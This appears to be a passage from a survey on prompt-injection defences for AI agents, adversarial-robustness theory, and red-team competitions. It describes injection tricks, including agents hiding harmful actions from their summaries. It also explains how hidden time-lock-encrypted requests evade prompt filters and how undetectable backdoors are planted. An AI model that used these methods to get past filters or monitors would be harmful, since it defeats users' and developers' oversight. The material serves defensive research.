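One way to defend an agent is to train its model to give some instructions priority over others. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything in a web page or tool output. The model trains on examples in which instructions conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranking one.

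SecAlign, by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, trains a model on inputs that contain an injected instruction. Each input comes with two answers, one that does what the user asked and one that follows the injected instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta-SecAlign is a later version of this method.

This is a harder lesson than refusing a jailbreak, where the model can reject the whole request. An agent that meets an injection has to ignore one passage and still use the rest of the page. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the usual training reward as

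r = U · (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent gets zero reward both for stopping as soon as it sees something suspicious and for obeying the attacker. Because the reward doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, training can leave the agent too cautious.

### When more training attacks did not help

Developers need many injections to train an agent against, and often use another language model to write them. This attacking model earns a reward whenever an injection works on the agent, and the developer saves every successful injection as training material. Intuitively, the attacking model with the most successes would provide the best training.

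He and colleagues tested this with two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, PISmith succeeded in 68.75 per cent of the cases and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each tool's injections, and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that neither copy was trained on.

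For each copy, the team reported the result of the most successful of the three attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection carried out the attacker's task in 47.5 per cent of the cases, compared with 27.5 per cent for the other. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the team picked the 40 cases because simple attacks already worked on them when the model had no protection. The percentages therefore show how often attacks succeeded in cases known to be vulnerable, rather than in typical tasks.

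The team repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the agent to copy recorded actions.

| Model and training method | Larger collection (PISmith) | Smaller collection (RL-Hammer) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
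| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is big. Even that difference could be due to chance, since two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least eight cases out of 40 about one time in ten. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

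He and colleagues suspect that the attacking models had become repetitive. Once a model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed their model meeting this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on many rewordings of the same trick may learn to resist only that trick.

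### PIPETTE's own method

PIPETTE rewards the attacking model for finding new strategies. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, X, and looks for a small set of basic strategies, D, that can be combined to reproduce them:

min over D, Γ of ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Γ records how much of each basic strategy goes into each description. The second term penalises large entries in Γ, so that each description uses only a few strategies. When a new injection works, another language model scores how well the known strategies explain it, from 0 to 1. The attacking model then receives a bonus of 1 − ES, where ES is this score, so it gets almost nothing for rewording an old trick and nearly the full bonus for an entirely new one.

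The agent's own training has two additions. The agent learns to check whether the latest data contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves a goal that the user authorised. It also receives a score for each token it writes:

r = ln( P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it) )

Suppose the agent writes the first token of a command to send an email. If that token has a probability of 2 per cent when the trainer tells the model to ignore the planted text and 60 per cent when the trainer tells it to obey, the score is ln(0.02/0.60) ≈ −3.4, and training makes the token less likely. The score identifies the point where the agent went wrong, which a single reward for the whole task can't do.

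He and colleagues tested the result with two automated searches. In each, a language model kept rewriting the injection after seeing how the agent responded. One search, TAP, made up to 250 attempts at each case, and the other, a genetic search, made up to 248. The attack columns in the table give the share of the 40 cases in which at least one attempt worked.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | TAP | Genetic search |
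|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40.2% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 29.9% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 93.8% | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 84.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 92.8% | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50.5% | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 49.5% | 5% | 10% |

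SecOPD trains an agent to behave as a copy of itself would if the injection weren't there. Like Meta-SecAlign, it prevented most of the fixed attacks but lowered the share of tasks completed by about ten percentage points. PIPETTE hardly reduced task completion when there was no attack, but under attack it lowered the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed from 97.5 per cent to between 87.5 and 90 per cent.

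OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with an instruction hierarchy, but the genetic search still succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. The hierarchy wasn't enough against an attacker with 248 attempts, though it is hard to say how much it helped because there was no version of the model without it to compare.

PIPETTE's low rates also come from a limited test. The attacking model had only 4 billion weights, and the researchers acknowledge that more attempts might succeed more often. The searches adapted to the agent's responses, but they used standard prompts with no advice on defeating PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about its checks might write text that makes the harmful action look like part of the user's request.

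*SIEVE* (2025) tried this kind of attack on a different defence, which scores an agent's planned actions and examines some of them more closely. The attacking model was given the scoring rules and threshold, and it rewrote each injection to make the action seem necessary. The attack success rate rose from 5.94 to 7.5 per cent, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 43.8 to 38.4 per cent. The defence held up fairly well, but the attacker had only one attempt per case and could change only the wording.

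### Markers and detectors

Defences can also change a model's input or what its outputs can do, without changing its weights. He et al. compared several such defences on Qwen3-4B, running each of five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Markers around fetched text (Spotlighting) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
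| Repeating the user's request after it (Sandwiching) | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Injection detector (PIGuard) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Separate planner and reader (CaMeL) | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

Markers barely reduced the success rate of an attack that imitated a chatbot's own formatting, from 46.2 to 45.7 per cent. Repeating the user's request worked better, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubt it would stop an adaptive attacker, who could tell the model to ignore any later instructions.

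The detector is a safeguard classifier that discards any document it flags. This removes the injection, but also the information the user wanted. If someone hid an injection in an invoice, the agent wouldn't pay the attacker, but it couldn't pay the supplier either. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

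CaMeL, whose designers include Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, divides the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request but no fetched text, and writes a short program. The reader processes the fetched text but has no tools. For the garden centre, the planner might write a program that opens the page, uses the reader to extract Saturday's opening time and creates one calendar event. The sentence about tulips reaches only the reader, which can't create a second event.

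The planted text could still make the reader return the wrong opening time. Similarly, Debenedetti and colleagues note that if a user asks for a good hotel, a hotel's listing can contain text that makes the model choose that hotel. The plan then runs as intended but gives the user bad advice. CaMeL's separation therefore protects against unauthorised actions much better than against false information. A poisoned tool description may also get around the separation, because the planner has to know what the tools do.

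CaMeL works poorly on tasks that an agent can't plan in advance, such as "do whatever this email asks". In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, it lowered task completion by about four percentage points without an attack and seven under attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, it didn't lower completion without an attack, but lowered it by about five points under attack. CaMeL's attack success rates were measured with fixed injections, but its main protection doesn't depend on recognising them, so new wording should affect it less than it would a detector.

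EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports on an extension by James Peters-Gill and colleagues for groups of agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separate safeguards on each agent.

A simpler approach is least privilege, giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current task. In Debenedetti and colleagues' version, the model chose its tools before it read any untrusted text. An agent summarising email would keep the tool for reading messages but not the one for sending them. This restriction reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5 per cent, or about 47 of the 629 cases.

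In 17 per cent of the cases, or about 107, the user's task required all the tools that the attacker needed. If all 47 successful attacks were among these cases, the attack still worked in about 44 per cent of them, close to the 47.7 per cent success rate without a defence. Removing tools makes fewer attacks possible, but probably doesn't make the model better at resisting the rest. This defence also fails when the agent has to work out which tools it needs as it goes along.

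For such tasks, the program can ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as payments and messages to new recipients. The confirmation should show the recipient and amount from the command itself, because an agent influenced by an attacker might describe the payment misleadingly. Each request takes the user time, and people who approve a hundred legitimate payments may not look carefully at the next one. AgentDojo doesn't simulate a user who approves or rejects actions, so its scores don't measure how many attacks confirmation would stop or how often it would interrupt the user.

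## Theory of why the weaknesses exist and what can be guaranteed

The four main explanations for adversarial examples in image classifiers differ on whether the cause lies in the network, its training data or the nature of high-dimensional spaces, and therefore on which remedies could work. The explanations are compatible, so more than one may be right.

### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to linearity, which lets many tiny changes to an input add up to a large shift in a network's score. If that is right, one gradient step should be enough to fool the network, and in their tests it was enough for most images.

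Networks are close to linear only near the original image. If they were linear throughout, a change sixteen times as large would shift the score sixteen times as far. On ImageNet, however, raising the limit on the size of the change by that much made the one-step attack little more effective.

Linearity isn't enough to cause the problem either. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained purely linear networks on an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input. When a network had as many internal numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a network responds to changes that people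 ignore.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks respond to adversarial changes to an image because those changes carry real information. For example, photographs of cats might share a faint texture that people never notice but that helps to tell cats from dogs. A network trained only to be accurate will use that texture, so an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

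The main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on these images. To a person, the training images would look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. The new network still classified many unaltered images correctly, so it must have learned something useful from the faint patterns that the attack had added.

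Ilyas and colleagues' explanation predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data will learn the same patterns. It also predicts that adversarial training will reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because the network can no longer rely on some useful patterns. Both predictions are correct, but other explanations make them too. Their explanation also doesn't specify which patterns an attack on a particular network will use.

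### The geometry of high-dimensional data

Other theorists, including Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, point to the number of dimensions. Suppose an "image" consists of 150,528 independent random numbers (as many as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels), each drawn from a standard bell curve. The straight-line length of such a list is typically √150,528 ≈ 388. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1 per cent of these images wrong. However its errors are arranged, at least half of all images lie within a distance of

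Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33

of an error. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. A change of 0.6 per cent of the image's length is therefore enough to cause a mistake in at least half of cases. With only four numbers, the typical length is about 2, so the same distance would be a very large change.

If photographs behaved like these random lists, every classifier with a noticeable error rate would be vulnerable, whatever its design. But photographs are highly structured, and the changes that fool ordinary networks don't fool people. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted attacks far better than an ordinary one, even though it made more errors on unaltered images. Geometry may limit robustness, but ordinary networks are much more fragile than that limit requires.

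### Superposition

The most recent explanation traces the weaknesses to how networks store information. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of such lists. If the directions were all at right angles to each other, a layer could store only as many features as it has numbers. Networks store many more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens.

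Suppose a network represents four classes with only two internal numbers. The first is positive for cats and negative for ships, and the second is positive for dogs and negative for trucks. An image with 0.6 units of evidence for a cat and 0.5 for a dog produces (0.6, 0.5), so the network classifies it as a cat. If an attacker adds 0.15 units of evidence for a ship, the numbers become (0.45, 0.5) and the label changes to "dog", although the evidence for a cat is still the strongest. A network with a separate number for each class would still classify the image as a cat.

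In general, the network's reading of feature j is

reading = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is the strength of a feature and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is the interference from other features. It usually stays small because an ordinary image contains few features at once, but an attacker can raise many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts the form of a successful attack from the directions a network uses. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). Attacks also transferred more often between networks that arranged their features similarly. They transferred 5 per cent of the time when the training data left the arrangement to chance, and 98 per cent when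 correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

The team then put a narrow layer near the end of real image classifiers. An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". The table shows how well the overlap between class directions predicted these changes on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

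| Numbers in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works best in networks whose narrow layer is too small for them to classify well. It explains little when that layer has ten numbers, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with no narrow layer can still lose all their accuracy under attack. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in those networks, though features in earlier layers may also overlap. A common training technique that penalises large weights can also make a network use fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened this penalty in a network without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause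 vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition and vulnerability to attack affect each other, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. When they changed the data to increase superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

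The researchers could test only the effect of adversarial training in ResNet18, a real image classifier, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They measured superposition indirectly, by training a second network to rewrite the classifier's internal numbers as a combination of a few features. This worked better for adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests they have less superposition. But Ilyas and colleagues' explanation also fits this result, since a network that has learned to ignore brittle patterns has fewer features to store.

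### Randomised smoothing

A developer can guarantee some robustness without knowing which explanation is right. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do this with any classifier that copes well with random noise. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every value, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. If that label wins a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than one half, then no change with a straight-line (L2) length below

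R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer.

The proof relies on the fact that changing an image by δ merely shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of δ. The worst case is a flat boundary between the winning label and the rest, with the cloud moving straight towards it. The winning share then falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With any smaller change, the label keeps its majority. A more precise formula, which *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses, also takes account of the runner-up's share and can give a larger radius.

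With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.0017, or 0.42 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows 4 steps on every value, which corresponds to a radius of about 6.1 for an image of this size. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with p = 0.999 would take σ ≈ 2. The noise added to each value would then typically be twice the difference between black and white, which would hide the picture.

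In practice, the developer has to estimate p from a sample. The certificate therefore has a small chance α of being wrong, and the procedure may not produce one at all, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label and α = 0.001, the developer can conclude only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius to just 1.91 and takes a hundred times as much computation.

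Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier achieved a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5. This means that it labelled about half of the test images correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image of length less than 0.5 could alter the label.

### The Shadow attack and the limits of a certificate

If someone darkens every value in the same image by 10 steps, a viewer would barely notice. But the change has a length of 15.2, nearly 24 times the certified radius of 0.64, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

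The Shadow attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), exploits this gap with large changes that still look natural, causing the defence to certify the wrong label. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the altered image ends up far inside the region of the wrong label, surrounded by images that get the same label.

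The certificate is still mathematically valid, but it guarantees only that small changes to the image the system received won't alter its label. The label may still be wrong, and someone may have altered the image beforehand. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that the Shadow images are technically outside the threat model, but real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. A content filter certified against faint pixel changes would offer no guarantee against someone who tints a banned picture.

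### Wolf and colleagues on prompts

Prompts have no natural ε, and theorists have mostly proved limits on defences rather than guarantees. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's probabilities as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Safety training makes α small. But a prompt that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts the weight towards P₋, just as evidence shifts belief in a hypothesis. Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under P₋. The odds in favour of P₋ start at 1 to 999 and double with every sentence. After 10 sentences P₋ has about 51 per cent of the weight, and after 20 it has 99.9 per cent. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

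Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, some prompt can make the model behave almost as badly as P₋. They also proved that, if the two parts' predictions differ by no more than a set limit, a protective system prompt does not guarantee good behaviour and a user can draw out bad behaviour gradually over a conversation. Choosing the best of several answers doesn't guarantee safety either.

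The theorem doesn't depend on cryptography, but it assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets, that P₋ keeps behaving badly, and that prompts are long enough to shift the weight. The team found supporting evidence in the LLaMA family of models, but training might break these conditions. For example, Qi and colleagues train models to switch from a harmful answer to a refusal, which makes harmful text a weaker predictor of more harmful text. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a behaviour that training had removed completely, although developers have no reliable way to check that it has gone.

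### Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved by altering it slightly, such as by changing the last digits of the amount.

The company can do this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It adds a component that treats a few unimportant digits of each application as a signature of the rest, and approves the loan if the signature is valid. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find an application on which the altered and unaltered classifiers differ. Seeing some applications with valid signatures wouldn't help a customer make new ones either. This assumes only that secure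 digital signatures exist.

A bank that examined the classifier's code might notice the signature check, so the researchers designed another backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that transforms the inputs using randomly chosen numbers and trains only the final layer. The company follows the method exactly but rigs the random numbers. Even someone with the complete classifier and its training data can't efficiently detect the rigging, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can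 understand it.

These theorems assume that the attacker trains the model, so they don't show that someone who plants pages on the web could create an undetectable backdoor. They imply that no efficient test can certify every robust classifier from an untrusted supplier, because a classifier with an adversarial example for every input can be indistinguishable from one with none.

Some remedies don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training method, which works only if the bank knows which method it wants. Further training is less reliable, because the signature backdoor can survive it. Randomised smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the bank knows how large a change to the input can trigger it, but a supplier who knows the noise level σ can design a trigger that needs a larger change.

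### Ball and colleagues on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check prompts without seeing a model's internal workings. It proves that for some models, no such filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n = p × q each time. Take p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the final remainder is 16. Someone who knows p and q can instead divide the exponent 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40 and use the remainder, 24, as the new exponent. Dividing 2²⁴ by n also leaves 16. If t were a billion, a solver without the factors would have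 to do a billion squarings one after another, but the puzzle's maker would still never need an exponent above 39. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick its words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request to generate an innocent-looking text. The target model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and it can't distinguish the text from ordinary text.

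Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, since they built it to look for hidden puzzles. The theorem shows that such models can exist, not that every prompt filter fails on every model. But they argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

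They also proved that some harmful outputs can get past filters that are more powerful than the model. This result applies only when harm is hard to recognise, for instance in a complex business plan with hidden consequences. It doesn't rule out a safeguard classifier catching plain instructions for a weapon, even if the request for them was hidden. The theorem on prompts also doesn't cover the linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues used, because the probe reads the chatbot's internal numbers.

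In other versions of the theorem, the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a public key that the attacker can use. Prompt filters then fail even with much more computing time. These versions need only one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption, rather than time-lock puzzles.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing belief about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The hypothesis was that any algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. As Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time of about

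2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

None of these theorems assumes the exponential time hypothesis. Most modern cryptography relies on a weaker assumption, roughly that no algorithm breaks it in polynomial time (a fixed power of n, such as n³). The new algorithm is much slower than that, and it doesn't apply to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

A practical proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, would undermine all the cryptographic assumptions in the table. Fortnow still described the question as open on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

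| Theorem | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, prompts | Conditions on the model's probabilities | Unaffected |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature backdoor | Secure digital signatures exist | Stands, though some schemes in use may be weak |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | Problems on general lattices are hard | Stands |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | Finding a planted pattern in random data is hard | No effect from the 3-SAT algorithm |
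| Ball and colleagues, fast prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles exist | No public break, but less certain for the RSA version |
| Ball and colleagues, cooperating model | One-way functions or public-key encryption exist | Stands, though some schemes in use may be weak |

The lattice assumption has had the most direct test. In November Anthropic released a quantum attack on structured lattices, which underlie several new encryption standards. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor relies on unstructured lattices. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices and said that other results in the release strengthened the case for them. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, and these attacks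 do use the 3-SAT result.

The hidden-pattern assumption is related to the planted clique problem, in which a solver has to find a group of points that someone has secretly connected to one another in a random network. A known algorithm solves that problem in time n^(O(log n)), far less than the new 3-SAT algorithm takes, so the refutation offers no improvement. The hidden-pattern assumption has had less scrutiny than the assumptions used to protect everyday communications.

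The RSA version of the time-lock puzzle is harder to assess. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that social-media claims of a break in RSA, an encryption system based on numbers of the form p × q, were false. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems, but said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem from RSA.

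Breaking one cryptographic scheme wouldn't necessarily overturn the theorems. A theorem that assumes only that secure signatures or public-key encryption exist still holds as long as one such scheme is secure. Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from a lattice problem, and Ball and colleagues discuss how their proof might use puzzles other than the RSA-based one.

### Worst cases, costs and limits on actions

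A proof that an attack exists doesn't show how hard the attack is to find. Anthropic's paid testers sent about 198,000 queries to the company's latest safeguard system and found one serious vulnerability. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is compatible with that result, but it would also be compatible with finding a vulnerability on the first query. A company that wants to deter attackers needs to know how hard attacks on its system are to find, and it can only learn this by testing.

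The lattice attack is an extreme example of a major theoretical advance that is impractical to use. Its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks, but CIRG estimates that using it on even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The effort an attack requires can fall once someone has found a method, as it did for jailbreaks when attackers automated the search.

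Developers can also avoid some of the theorems' consequences by limiting what a system may do. Ball's and Goldwasser's results concern detecting bad prompts, outputs and backdoors, while Wolf's concerns the text a model writes. Taking away an agent's tools, or separating its planner from its reader as CaMeL does, can prevent an unauthorised action even if no filter could detect the hidden instruction behind it. The bank could require an employee to approve every large loan, which would limit the losses from a backdoor it can't detect.

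Such limits help little when the text itself is the harm, because a chatbot needs no tools to write propaganda or false medical advice.

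## Red-team competitions and official evaluations

Red-teaming measures how hard a system is to break in practice, which the theorems do not establish. A benchmark tests every model with the same list of attacks, whereas in a red-team exercise people or programs attack a working system and adapt their next attempt to its responses. Organisers often pay for successful attacks.

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but developers can train against them, and their attacks go out of date. In a red-team exercise, people can adapt their attacks to the defence, but nobody can repeat the exercise exactly, and its results depend on who took part, for how long and for how much money. Some organisers combine the two methods by holding a competition and turning the successful attacks into a benchmark.

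### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts.

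| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The formula can overstate the danger because published rates are averages over many scenarios. Suppose attackers try 100 scenarios 100 times each and succeed in 1 per cent of attempts. If every scenario is equally vulnerable, about 63 will be breached at least once. If one scenario fails every time and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1 per cent, but only one scenario will be breached, however many attempts are made. The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures and may be more likely to succeed on later attempts.

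In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, repeated prompt injections succeeded less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. VentureBeat reports that 17.8 per cent of first attempts succeeded when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached 86 per cent after only ten, so some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. An injection rate for this model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

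### Public competitions

HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest organised by Sander Schulhoff and colleagues, drew more than 600,000 prompts from about 2,800 people. Participants tried to make three language models ignore a developer's instructions and output a fixed phrase. The fixed phrase made success easy to check, but it was harmless, so the contest did not show whether the same tricks would produce dangerous content or actions.

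*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou and colleagues, describes a much larger contest in which participants competed for money by attacking AI agents. It was held on Gray Swan Arena, a platform run by a company that develops red-teaming tools. In one example, a user persuades an AI medical assistant over several messages to look up and reveal another patient's records. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 (about 3.3 per cent) succeeded. Even so, most of the forbidden behaviours could be produced in nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 queries.

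Gray Swan then ran a three-week contest on indirect injection, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* analyses. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In each scenario, a participant could write text into one email, file, web page or other source that the agent would read. The scenarios covered ordinary tool use, coding, and operating a computer through its screen.

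An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant checked a user's email for urgent messages. The attacker had to make it mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave the warning out of its summary. Software checked the action, and in most scenarios a language model scored the reply. Users rarely read the full record of what an agent did, so an attack hidden this way could go unnoticed for a long time.

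The requirement to hide the attack makes the success rates lower than in a test that counts only actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, 8.5 per cent. It took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply also met the attacker's conditions in about 53 per cent of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 per cent. Its reply met the conditions in 23.7 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it took that action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts.

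The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions.

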